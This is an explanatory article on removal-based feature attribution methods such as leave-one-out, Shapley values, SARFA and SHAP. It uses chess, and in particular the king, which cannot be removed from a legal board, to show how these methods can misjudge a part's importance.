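# Why removing a part can misjudge its importance: removal-based attribution and the chess king

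## What removal-based explanations measure

Removal-based explanation is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The user removes a part, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. For instance, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank can hide the applicant's income from the model and check whether it still rejects the application. The result is usually a set of attributions, which are scores for how much each part contributed to the output. The parts are most often input features (a pixel, a word, a patient's age), but the same procedure works on components inside a model.

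Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 methods, including several of the most widely used, share this mechanism. In their framework, three choices completely define a method.

One choice is how to remove a part. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so the method has to fill it with something, such as a zero, an average or a value from another case. Another choice is which behaviour to measure, which may be the prediction for a single input, the model's error on that input, or the average error over a whole dataset. The third is how to summarise the results. A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets of features to try, too many for anybody to read, so every method reduces the results to something shorter, usually a score for each feature or a short list of the influential ones.

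Occlusion, a method for image models, sets one patch of the image to zero at a time and reports how much the prediction changes. The permutation test replaces one feature's values with values from other rows of the data and measures how much worse the model does over the whole dataset. SHAP averages over many stand-in values, measures the effect on a single prediction, and summarises the results with the Shapley value (defined below). Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. So when two attribution methods give different results for the same prediction, the reason may be only that they fill the gap differently or track different outputs.

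Covert and colleagues point out that this scheme applies to any function that can accept missing inputs, not just machine learning models. Chess seems well suited to it because a missing knight leaves an empty square, which every chess program can already handle.

### The reasoning behind removal

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described the same idea in his method of difference, one of several methods he listed for inferring causes. It compares two cases that share every circumstance except one. If the phenomenon occurs only in the case with that circumstance, then the circumstance is "the effect, or the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause". *Mill's Methods of Induction*, which quotes this wording, gives the example of a smith who heats and hammers two identical pieces of iron in the same way but dips only one in water. If the dipped piece comes out harder,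 the difference in hardness is due to the dipping.

Psychologists also study how people reason by imagining something removed. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* distinguishes three ways of imagining a different past. An additive counterfactual adds an event that did not happen, as when a student who failed an exam imagines having gone to the review session he skipped. A subtractive one removes an event that did happen, as when people who missed a train think they would have caught it if they hadn't had a drink. A substitutive one replaces one event with another, as when the student imagines having spent the evening studying instead of playing video games. Covert and colleagues identify feature removal with the subtractive kind, and they suggest that this is why so many researchers arrived at it without having read any psychology. They add that feature removal identifies causes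 of the model's behaviour. If hiding a patient's age changes a diagnosis program's output a great deal, that alone is no evidence that age causes the disease.

Two limits of Mill's canon are easy to overlook when applying it to software. First, the comparison is valid only if the two cases differ in a single circumstance, and in practice removing one thing can disturb others. Second, the canon can show that the water was indispensable to the iron's hardness, but not how much of the hardness came from it. Attribution methods infer that amount from the size of the change in the output, and this extra step needs its own justification.

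### Two ways to score a part

Number the parts $1$ to $d$ and write $N$ for the whole set. A coalition $S$ is a subset of parts that the method treats as present while it treats the rest as absent. The word comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should divide what it earns together, and the parts are accordingly "players". The value function $v(S)$ is the rule that gives the model's output when only coalition $S$ is present. In the simplest version, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write out alongside two others, each absent feature takes its value from one fixed input $x'$, the baseline:

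$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the real values of the features in $S$, and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds the baseline values of all the others.

The leave-one-out score is the most direct use of such a function. It is the full output minus the output with one part absent:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes a wider view. Imagine that the parts arrive one at a time, in random order, and note how much the output rises when part $i$ comes in. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

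$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

A model with two features is enough to pull the two scores apart. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with zero as the stand-in for an absent feature. The full output is $1 \times 1 = 1$. With either feature absent, or both, the output is 0. So:

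- The leave-one-out score of feature 1 is $1 - 0 = 1$, and feature 2 gets the same.
- For the Shapley value there are two orders. If feature 1 arrives first it adds 0, and if it arrives second it adds 1. The average is $\tfrac12$, and again feature 2 gets the same.

The leave-one-out scores add up to 2, though the model's output was 1. Each feature's score equals the whole product, because removing either feature reduces the product to zero. The scores correctly measure how much would be lost if each feature alone were removed, but they double count if they are meant as shares of the output.

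The error can also go in the opposite direction. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a game of three players who are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 are worth 18 together, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. The leave-one-out column below comes from subtracting these figures.

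| Player | Worth alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 11.33 |
| Total | 32 | 13 | 25 |

Player 1 can earn 7 unaided but adds only 2 once the other two are there, because most of what player 1 brings they already have. Leave-one-out therefore hands out 13 of the 25 and leaves the rest to nobody. The Shapley values come to 25 exactly, and this is no accident. Shapley proved that his formula is the only way of scoring players that meets four conditions, or axioms:

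- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a part that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if two value functions are added together, each part's scores add together too.

The proof shows how the axioms determine the scores. It uses simple games, each worth 1 if a coalition contains every member of some group $T$ and 0 otherwise. The null-player axiom gives zero to everyone outside $T$, and symmetry and efficiency then force an equal split inside it, $1/|T|$ each. Every value function that assigns zero to the empty coalition is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines the scores in all other cases. The product model above is the simple game in which $T$ contains both features. If it multiplied ten features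 instead of two, each would still be indispensable but would score only a tenth. A necessary part can therefore have a modest score under these axioms.

Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and linearity, and fails only efficiency. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it divides the total while taking account of how the parts interact. That seems fair, but the axioms constrain only the step from $v$ to the scores. They don't guarantee that $v$ itself is meaningful, and Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution. The Shapley formula also needs a value for every coalition, including ones that nobody would ever meet in practice. The 32 pieces on a chessboard at the start of a game form about 4.3 billion coalitions. Practitioners reduce the computation by sampling some of the orders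 at random, but this doesn't help if some of the coalitions have no sensible value.

### Pieces, mate and engine evaluations

Each chess player starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. Players measure the strength of the pieces in pawns. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which describes how a machine might play the game, gives the usual values: queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, knight 3, pawn 1. Players use these values to judge exchanges. Other things being equal, giving up a rook for a bishop is a bad trade, but giving up a rook for a bishop and two pawns is about fair.

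A king under attack is in check, and its player must deal with the attack at once. If no legal move does so, the position is checkmate and the game ends, one move before the king could be captured. *Article 1* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, makes checkmate the object of the game. It also forbids players to leave their own king under attack or to capture the opponent's.

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves, and for any position it can also report an evaluation, a number for how well one side stands. There are two quite different ways to get that number. A static evaluation looks only at the board as it is. Shannon's example, which he offered as an illustration, adds up White's lead over Black in each thing it counts. With $\Delta$ for White's number minus Black's, it comes to:

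$$\text{score} = 200\,\Delta_{\text{king}} + 9\,\Delta_{\text{queen}} + 5\,\Delta_{\text{rook}} + 3\,(\Delta_{\text{bishop}} + \Delta_{\text{knight}}) + \Delta_{\text{pawn}} - \tfrac12\,\Delta_{\text{weak}} + \tfrac1{10}\,\Delta_{\text{moves}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ compares the two sides' doubled, backward and isolated pawns (three kinds of weak pawn), and $\Delta_{\text{moves}}$ compares the number of legal moves each side has. Shannon thought many other terms belonged in the sum. If we ignore the terms for weak pawns and legal moves, removal works well. Removing a white rook lowers the total by 5 whatever else is on the board, so its leave-one-out score and its Shapley value are both 5. The two scores always agree when a function simply adds up the values of its parts.

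Shannon saw that such a formula can be trusted only in quiet positions. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to take White's in return, a count made at that moment puts White nine pawns ahead, but the lead is gone one move later. Shannon therefore had the program search ahead. It tries each of its moves and each reply, continues to some depth, applies the static evaluation to the final positions, and works back, assuming that both sides choose what is best for them. In his small diagram, White has three moves and Black has three answers to each. Black's best answers leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, and the position is worth +1.

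Modern engines still work on this plan. Stockfish, a free engine much stronger than any human player, evaluates a position by searching ahead, using a small neural network for the static evaluations. The resulting number still looks like a count of pawns, but the developers have scaled it so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. Stockfish skips more than 90% of the possible moves to look deeper at the rest, so it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate for a while. A searched evaluation is therefore still an estimate, though a much better informed one than a static evaluation.

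Attributions can differ greatly depending on whether the value function counts material or uses search. Removing a knight always lowers a material count by 3. With an engine that searches, the evaluation might barely change or might fall to that of a lost game, depending on what the knight was doing. A value function that uses search can therefore reflect what a piece prevents as well as what it is worth in a trade.

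The king can't be traded, so it has no rate of exchange, and the customary list of values omits it. Shannon's formula includes it at 200, but he says that he put the figure in artificially to stand for checkmate and that any number larger than all the other terms combined would have served. Since each side has exactly one king in every legal position, $\Delta_{\text{king}}$ is always zero, and the biggest coefficient in the formula never changes the evaluation of a position that could occur in a game. It has an effect only when a king is missing, and then there is no game of chess to evaluate, because one side has no king to check or mate. An empty square can therefore represent an absent knight but not an absent king. A position without a king is also illegal, and Stockfish's developers warn that the engine may crash if given an illegal position.

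The king has no exchange value, but the whole game depends on it, and it is involved in almost everything that happens on the board. A player in check must respond to the check before pursuing any other plan. A piece that shields its king from attack may be unable to move at all, however powerful it normally is. The king matters mostly as a constraining element, a part that is important because of what it stops other parts, or the opponent, from doing.

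## How chess explanations have dealt with the king

Some chess teachers encourage students to imagine the board without a particular piece and ask whether the position would be better or worse. Several programs now do this with an engine to find out which pieces account for an evaluation or a move. They remove rooks, knights and pawns much as other removal methods remove pixels and words, but they leave the kings on the board.

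### Piece values in Stockfish

Stockfish has a command, `eval`, that prints a diagram of the board with a number under each piece. According to the source code, the engine calculates each number by evaluating the position with its neural network, removing the piece, evaluating again and recording the difference. It puts each piece back before removing the next. The result is a leave-one-out score that uses the static evaluation as its value function, without any search. The code exempts the kings with the condition `type_of(pc) != KING`, so the diagram shows them without a number. *The REAL value of chess pieces* describes a similar command, `/piecevalue`, in a browser extension for the chess site Lichess.

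The programmer Tomasz Sobczyk added the display in June 2021. His note on the change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), includes a sample position that the network evaluates at 1.54 pawns in White's favour. White's queen scores 12.4 there and Black's scores 5.04. Adding up all the numbers on the diagram, with Black's pieces counting against White, gives White a lead of about 16.2, more than ten times the evaluation. Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to any particular total, so this isn't a bug, but it would badly mislead anybody who read the scores as shares of the 1.54.

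The kings have no scores, but they affect the scores of other pieces. In the sample position, a black pawn on h4 scores +1.17, which means that White is better off with this enemy pawn on the board. The pawn is the only piece between a black rook on h5 and the white king on h1, so removing it exposes the king to the rook. The board without the pawn is illegal because it is Black's turn and Black could capture the king, but the network still produces a number for it.

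In another case, Black's bishop on g7 scores 3.32, while the one on e8 scores only 1.62. White's queen pins the bishop on e8 to Black's king, so the bishop can't legally move off the line between them. There may be other reasons for the gap, but the pin is an obvious one, and it exists only because the king is behind the bishop.

### The king's square as an index

The exemption for kings is hard to avoid because Stockfish's network doesn't treat the king as one input among many.

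*Stockfish NNUE* describes the original design, which came into use with Stockfish 12 in September 2020. The input has two halves, one for each king. Each input is 1 if a particular combination is on the board, such as "the king of this half is on g1 and there is a white rook on e3", and 0 if not. For each of the 64 king squares, there are inputs for ten kinds of other piece on 64 squares, plus one input left over from a version for shogi (Japanese chess), which makes $64 \times (64 \times 10 + 1) = 41{,}024$ inputs in each half. The version in Stockfish 14 also counts the kings among the pieces and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, has $11 \times 64 \times 64 = 45{,}056$ inputs in each half. A comment in Stockfish's code describes a later refinement that mirrors the board so that the king always stands on files e to h, which halves the number of king squares.

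A rook on e3 uses one network input when its king is on g1 and a different one when its king is on h1, so the network can learn a separate value for the rook in each case. An ordinary move changes only a few inputs, so the engine saves time by adjusting a running total instead of recomputing it. When a king moves, every input in its half may change, and the engine has to rebuild the total.

The engine still works this way, although the developers have added other kinds of input. In November 2025 they introduced "threat inputs", which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes roughly as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second. They kept the king-indexed inputs, and Stockfish 18 was the first release with both. Under a June 2026 change, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026), the engine still rebuilds the king-indexed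 part after any king move, but it needs to rebuild the threat inputs only when the king crosses the centre line of the board. The announcement of Stockfish 19, the current release, lists new inputs for pairs of pawns and the removal of redundant threat inputs, but no change to the king-indexed inputs.

Deleting the exemption from the code would not produce a sensible score for the king. Removing a rook switches off one king-indexed input in each half. Without White's king, there would be no square under which to look up any piece in White's half. A programmer could set that whole half to zero, but this would delete every piece from it, so the result would not be a score for the king. Stockfish 19 also checks positions more strictly than its predecessors, and it prints an error and shuts down when it receives an invalid one.

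Some chess networks allow the king's influence to be tested without creating an illegal position. *the king token*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes experiments on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, that predicts chess moves. This network keeps a separate list of numbers, called a token, for the king. The author divided the king's token by ten just before the final layer that picks a move, and left the board unchanged. Where the probability of a king move had been above 10%, it generally fell below 1%. It fell less when the king was in check, when the king was the only piece left, and when castling was natural (castling also moves a rook, whose token was unchanged). This is good evidence that the token helps decide whether the king moves. It is much weaker evidence about how the king affects other pieces, because by the last layer their tokens may already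 contain whatever the network has computed about the king.

### Explaining a move: SARFA

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) set out in *Explain Your Move* to explain a program's choice of move, rather than its evaluation, which is what Stockfish's display explains. They write on their project page, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), that they wanted to know which pieces influenced the self-taught chess program AlphaZero's choice of move, and that existing methods missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones.

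Removing a piece can misjudge its importance, as in a position where White plays a bishop to b6. The move traps Black's queen and a rook, and it works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's own queen, on d1, plays no part in this. But White's position is far worse without a queen, so a method that measures the drop in evaluation will rank the queen as important.

SARFA looks at how attractive the chosen move is compared with the alternatives. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the engine's estimate of how well move $a$ turns out in position $s$, and let $\hat a$ be the move it chose. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these estimates into probabilities (the sum is over all the moves $b$ in the comparison):

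$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Removing a piece gives a new position $s'$, and the first part of the score is the drop in the chosen move's probability, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$. If removing the queen makes every move worse by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and $\Delta p$ is zero.

The second ingredient measures whether the other moves kept their standing relative to one another. Puri and colleagues leave out $\hat a$, rescale the probabilities of the remaining moves so that they add up to 1, and compare them before and after the removal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. They convert it to a number between 0 and 1 and combine the two ingredients with a harmonic mean:

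$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose removing a knight lowers the chosen move's probability by 0.6. If the relative probabilities of the other moves stay the same, $K = 1$ and the knight scores 0.75. If they change enough that $D_{KL} = 4$, then $K = 0.2$ and the score falls to 0.3.

Puri and colleagues don't remove a piece if the resulting position would be illegal, and they give the king as their example. In their limitations section, they say that without this ban the method would try to score kings by removing them. The ban also excludes some other pieces. Suppose it is White's turn and a black rook stands between a white bishop and the black king. Removing the rook would leave Black in check on White's turn, which is illegal, so the method can't score the rook. It also couldn't score a white knight in the rook's place, even though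 the threat to uncover a check by moving it may be the most important thing in the position.

The formula also handles pieces that restrict others poorly. It includes only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. If a black bishop pins a white knight to its king, removing the bishop makes the knight's moves legal, but SARFA excludes them because they weren't legal before, even though preventing them may have been the bishop's only function. A piece that limits many moves at once will also tend to get a low $K$, because removing it changes how the other moves compare. This is reasonable for finding the pieces behind one particular move, but it is a handicap for finding constraining elements.

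Within these limits, SARFA did well in tests. Puri and colleagues showed fifteen puzzles to forty good club players, rated between 1600 and 2000 Elo. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map of important pieces from SARFA or one of two other methods. The earlier method by Greydanus and colleagues measures changes in the overall evaluation and in the probabilities of all moves, while the method by Iyer and colleagues measures the change in $Q$ for the chosen move alone.

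| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text doesn't match these figures. It describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but players who saw them solved less than half as many puzzles as players without one, and took longer. The introduction also reports that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but both numbers are hard to derive from the table. The paper gives no margins of error. If the table is right, the most striking result may be that two of the three kinds of map made players worse, apparently because the explanations they gave were plausible but wrong.

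The second test used 100 puzzles, each with one correct move. For each puzzle, three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered to that move, and the majority decided. SARFA's scores reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.92. This is the chance that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUC stayed at 0.92 when Puri and colleagues first removed a random piece that the experts, or SARFA, had considered unimportant. This is strong agreement, but it concerns the pieces that take part in a tactic, and SARFA would necessarily miss any king that an expert marked.

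In one of their own examples, White gives up the queen by capturing on h7, the black king has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate from h5, because a white bishop guards the king's escape square on g6. The map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop. Every step of the explanation is about the black king, but the map can't highlight the king.

### Shapley values with both kings fixed

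SARFA removes one piece at a time. Puri and colleagues list this as one of its limitations because it ignores how pieces depend on one another. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removes pieces in all combinations to compute Shapley values.

An engine's evaluation is awkward for this purpose, because engines often represent a forced checkmate by some huge arbitrary number, which would swamp any average. Spinnato therefore converts the evaluation $s$, in hundredths of a pawn, to an estimated probability that White wins:

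$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta s)}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.00368$$

An even position gives 0.5, a lead of one pawn gives about 0.59, and a forced mate gives practically 1 or 0.

The players in the cooperative game are all the pieces except the kings, which stay on their squares in every coalition. The empty coalition is therefore a board with only the two kings. This position is a draw, so its value is 0.5, and the pieces' scores add up to the evaluation of the full position minus 0.5.

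Spinnato's smallest example has White with a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, against a king on c7 and a queen on c6. It is White's turn. There are only eight coalitions:

| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning probability |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook e3 | 98% |
| Rook e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Queen and rook e3 | 28.3% |
| Queen and rook e4 | 27.7% |
| All three | 50% |

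The queen's score comes from four comparisons. Adding the queen to the bare kings lowers White's chances by 48.3 points. Adding it to one rook lowers them by 70.6 or 69.7, depending on which rook, and adding it to both rooks lowers them by 49.7. The Shapley formula weights the first and last comparisons by $\tfrac13$ each and the middle two by $\tfrac16$ each, so the queen scores −0.56. Each rook scores +0.28, and the total is zero, as it should be for an even position.

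These numbers are correct as Shapley values, and they show the effect of holding the kings fixed. A single rook raises White's chances from 50% to about 98% and is credited with the whole increase. But a rook can't force checkmate without its own king, which has to help drive the other king back. The kings in the example contribute a good deal, and their contribution is credited to the other pieces. The two rooks also receive the same value, although the queen pins the one on e4 to the white king and the other is free to move.

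For ordinary pieces, the results often agree with what a chess teacher would say. In one endgame, a white rook with open lines scores +0.56, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns scores only −0.32. In another, a bishop that can switch quickly from one side of the board to the other scores 0.36 in its owner's favour, and the knight it faces only 0.26. So a Shapley value based on an engine that searches can show that a piece is restricted, but it is less good at crediting a king for restricting it.

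The calculation takes a lot of computing. Spinnato used Stockfish 17.1, allowed five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one, and capped the number of altered positions at 10,000. The practical limit was about 14 pieces besides the kings, which form 16,384 coalitions and took around five minutes on a laptop. Spinnato also warns that a Shapley value is an average over many boards, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the piece from the actual position, and it isn't a guide to what a player should do.

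### Boards that the rules forbid

Even with both kings on the board, a coalition can be illegal, most often because the side not to move is in check. Spinnato first switches the side to move. If the position is still invalid, Spinnato assigns it a value of 0.5, as if it were a draw.

Both repairs can distort the scores of pieces that give check or block one. A marginal contribution is supposed to compare two boards that differ by only one piece. Suppose it is White's turn and White can capture an undefended black queen. Now add a white rook that attacks the black king. The board is illegal with White to move, so the first repair gives the move to Black, who can deal with the check and perhaps save the queen. The difference in value between the two boards then includes both the effect of the rook and the effect of White losing a turn, and all of it is credited to the rook. Two circumstances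 have changed at once, which is the same problem that arose with Mill's method of difference.

If the check is checkmate, the error is in the opposite direction. Spinnato's example of a "self-blocking pawn" depends on this. It is White's move, and White has a pawn on f4 in front of a rook on f3, with the black king further up the same file on f7. Black is winning, and White's chances are 3.1%. The pawn scores −0.16, and Spinnato explains that without it White would have checkmate in several of the altered positions.

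One of those positions is the full board minus the pawn. The rook then attacks the black king while it is White's turn, so the board is illegal. After the switch it is Black's turn, Black has no way out of check, and White's chances go from 3.1% to practically 100%. There are nine pieces besides the kings, so this comparison has a weight of one ninth and contributes about −0.11, roughly two thirds of the pawn's score. If Spinnato had used the value of 0.5 for this board instead, the contribution would have been only about −0.05. The pawn does block the rook, and a player may find that useful to know. But the size of the score depends heavily on the repair, which in effect lets White give checkmate without using a move. The rook on f3 is present in half of the pawn's comparisons, and in each of those the board without the pawn is illegal.

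Switching the turn fails when both kings are in check, because the position is illegal whoever is to move. This happens in another of Spinnato's examples, where White has a king on g7, a queen on c7 and a bishop on f3, and Black has a king on a8, a rook on a7 and a queen on b7. Black's queen pins White's queen, and White's bishop pins Black's queen. Of the 16 coalitions, the four that include the bishop but not the black queen are illegal as they stand. Switching the turn repairs three of them. In the fourth, only the bishop and the black rook remain, each attacks the enemy king, and the board gets 0.5. This does little harm here, since a bishop against a rook is usually a draw. In a position that White was otherwise winning, a piece whose addition put both kings in check would appear to lower White's score by nearly half a point.

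### The king move in Khismatullin–Eljanov

The position with the two pins is a puzzle whose solution starts with 1.Kh8, a king move that frees White's queen from the pin. If Black then captures the bishop, White's queen gives checkmate on c8. Spinnato suggests that a student could use the scores to find the king move indirectly. The student would notice that the queen's score of 0.58 is surprisingly close to the bishop's 0.41, infer that something must be restricting the queen, and conclude that the piece to move is probably the bishop or the king. This is a sensible use of the scores, but the student has to work out the king's role without them.

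Spinnato's clearest example of the limitation comes from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov at the European Individual Championship in Jerusalem. White has a queen on f8, a rook on d1, a king on f1 and five pawns. Black's queen on c2 attacks the undefended rook. The best move is 44.Kg1, which lets Black's queen take the rook with check.

The Shapley values are +0.51 for White's queen, −0.45 for Black's queen and +0.30 for the white rook, which White is prepared to lose but which has the third-largest score on the board. Black's pawn on d3 scores −0.15, and Spinnato points out that White has a checkmate in several of the altered positions without that pawn. The king makes the best move but has no score. More computing time wouldn't change that, because the method never compares two boards that differ in anything about the king.

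Other researchers have looked for alternatives to removing pieces. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, rejected altered boards for chess because they saw no obvious way to keep such a board close to the original. Instead, they mapped the information that a network uses. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* still uses altered boards but also moves pieces to other squares, so that even a king can get a score.

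## What happens when the king is counted as removable

The simplest way to score the king is to drop its exemption and remove it like any other piece. The analyst then has to decide what a board without a king is worth. Chess players have the same difficulty. In *Thoughts On the Relative Value of the Pieces*, Kowal puts the king's value at either zero, because nobody can exchange it, or infinity, because the object of the game is to give mate. The king's Shapley score can be zero, very large or anything in between, depending on the value the analyst picks for the kingless board.

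### The king as a veto player

A veto player is a player without whom every coalition is worth nothing or is invalid. To treat White's king as one, leave Black's king on the board throughout and let the players be White's king $K$ and the $n$ other pieces. Let $w(S)$ be the evaluation of the board with both kings and the pieces in $S$, and let $c$ be the value that the analyst assigns to any board without White's king:

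$$v(S \cup \{K\}) = w(S), \qquad v(S) = c$$

In a random order of arrival, the king is equally likely to come in after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of pieces up to $n$. The board is worth $c$ just before the king arrives, whatever is on it, and $w(S)$ just after. If $\bar w_k$ is the average of $w$ over all coalitions of $k$ pieces, the king's Shapley value is

$$\phi_K = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} \bar w_k \; - \; c$$

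Any other piece gets no credit if it arrives before the king, because the board is worth $c$ with or without it. If it arrives later, its credit is the value it adds to the pieces already there.

The result is simplest when each piece $i$ always adds the same amount $a_i$, so that $w(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$, where $b$ is the value of a board with only the two kings. On average half of the pieces are there when the king arrives, and each piece arrives after the king in half of the orders. So:

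$$\phi_K = b - c + \tfrac12 \sum_i a_i, \qquad \phi_i = \tfrac12 a_i$$

Suppose White has a rook that adds 0.3 to the probability of winning and a pawn that adds 0.1. (These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. A real rook against a bare king adds far more.) The bare kings are worth 0.5, so the full board is worth 0.9. The king can be added when the board has neither piece, one of them or both, and the average values after it is added are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.7, from which we subtract $c$.

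| | King | Rook | Pawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King fixed | no score | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| King removable, $c = 0$ | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| King removable, $c = 0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The rook and the pawn each lose half their score when the king becomes removable, although nothing about them has changed. The same arithmetic appears in a standard economics example, where a business earns nothing without its owner and each of $m$ workers adds $p$ to the profit. The owner's Shapley value is $mp/2$ and each worker's is $p/2$. This may be a reasonable way to divide a profit, since an owner can withdraw the capital. A king can't leave the board, so it's less clear why it should receive half of the rook's contribution.

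### The choice of c

Raising $c$ lowers the king's score by the same amount and doesn't change the other scores. In the example, the king outranks the rook if $c$ is below 0.55, ranks below the pawn if $c$ is above 0.65, and has a negative score if $c$ is above 0.7. An analyst can therefore put the king anywhere in the ranking by choosing $c$, without learning anything new about the position.

There are reasons for both values in the table, but neither can be checked, because the rules of chess don't give a result for a game without a king. A value of 0 treats a missing king as a loss, since the closest thing to losing a king in real chess is checkmate. A value of 0.5 treats the board as having no winner, and it is also the score that Spinnato falls back on for invalid boards.

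The mathematics doesn't determine $c$ either. Rozemberczki and colleagues follow the usual convention that the empty coalition is worth zero, but an analyst who prefers $c = 0.5$ can satisfy it by subtracting 0.5 from the value of every board. This leaves the scores unchanged, because Shapley values depend only on differences. The scores still depend on $b - c$, the difference in value between a board with two kings and a board with one. Leave-one-out scores have the same problem, because the king's would be $0.9 - c$.

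Real evaluations are rarely additive, but the general formula still applies. In Spinnato's example of two white rooks against a black queen, the average winning probabilities with 0, 1, 2 and 3 pieces besides the kings are 50%, 66%, 51.9% and 50%. If White's king is removable, it scores 0.54 with $c = 0$ and 0.04 with $c = 0.5$. The queen's score shrinks from −0.56 to −0.28, and each rook's from +0.28 to +0.12. The rooks lose more than half because a rook adds most in the orders where it is placed early, with few other pieces on the board, and in those orders the king has often not been placed yet.

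If Black's king is removable too, the analyst needs three constants: one for a board without White's king, one for a board without Black's, and one for a board with neither. Suppose these are 0, 1 and 0.5. In the example with the rook and pawn, White's king scores about 0.63 and Black's about −0.37. The rook adds its 0.3 only when it is placed after both kings, which happens in a third of the orders, so its score falls to 0.1. Black's king gets another third of the rook's contribution, as credit for helping White.

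One quantity doesn't depend on $c$ at all. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, gives a formula for the interaction between players, which shows whether they add more together than they do separately. For the king and a piece $i$, it is a weighted average, over coalitions $S$ of the other pieces, of

$$v(S \cup \{K, i\}) - v(S \cup \{K\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) + v(S)$$

The last two terms are both values of boards without White's king, so they equal $c$ and cancel. This leaves $w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)$, the value the piece adds when the king is present, weighted as in the Shapley formula with the king fixed. The interaction is therefore 0.3 between king and rook and 0.1 between king and pawn. These are the values in the first row of the table, so eliminating the arbitrary constant gives the same scores as the calculation in which the king had no score.

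### A bad square or too little material

If all analysts used $c = 0$, the king's score would be comparable across positions, but it would still be a poor measure of how well the king is placed. Two bare kings draw wherever they stand, so $b$ is always 0.5. The king's square can therefore affect its score only by changing what the other pieces add.

If White's king in the example were on an exposed square and the rook had to stay nearby to protect it, the rook might add only 0.1 instead of 0.3. The king's score would then drop from 0.7 to 0.6. The score would also be 0.6 if the king were safe but White had a weaker piece in place of the rook, and this piece added 0.1. Every coalition has the same value in both cases, so no method that uses only these values could distinguish a badly placed king from a shortage of material.

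By the same formula, an extra pawn worth 0.1 would raise the king's score by 0.05 even if the pawn had nothing to do with the king. In his list of chess principles, Shannon separated the values of the pieces from the exposure of the king, which he considered a weakness until the endgame.

### Shannon's 200 points

Shannon's evaluation formula gives the king 200 points, more than all of a side's other pieces combined. Even if White had promoted all eight pawns to queens and still had every original piece, the pieces other than the king would total 103 points.

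Shannon's formula adds up the values of the pieces, so the king's leave-one-out score and Shapley value are both 200, and a rook is worth 5 with or without a king. Removing the king lowers a board's value by 200 rather than setting it to a constant, so the king is not a veto player in this formula.

Shannon could choose the king's value freely because he needed it only to choose moves. A program that searches ahead only checks which evaluation is higher, so it would pick the same moves if the king were worth 1,000 instead of 200. In an attribution, the number itself is the result, so the same change would raise the king's score fivefold. Raising the score without limit gives Kowal's infinite value.

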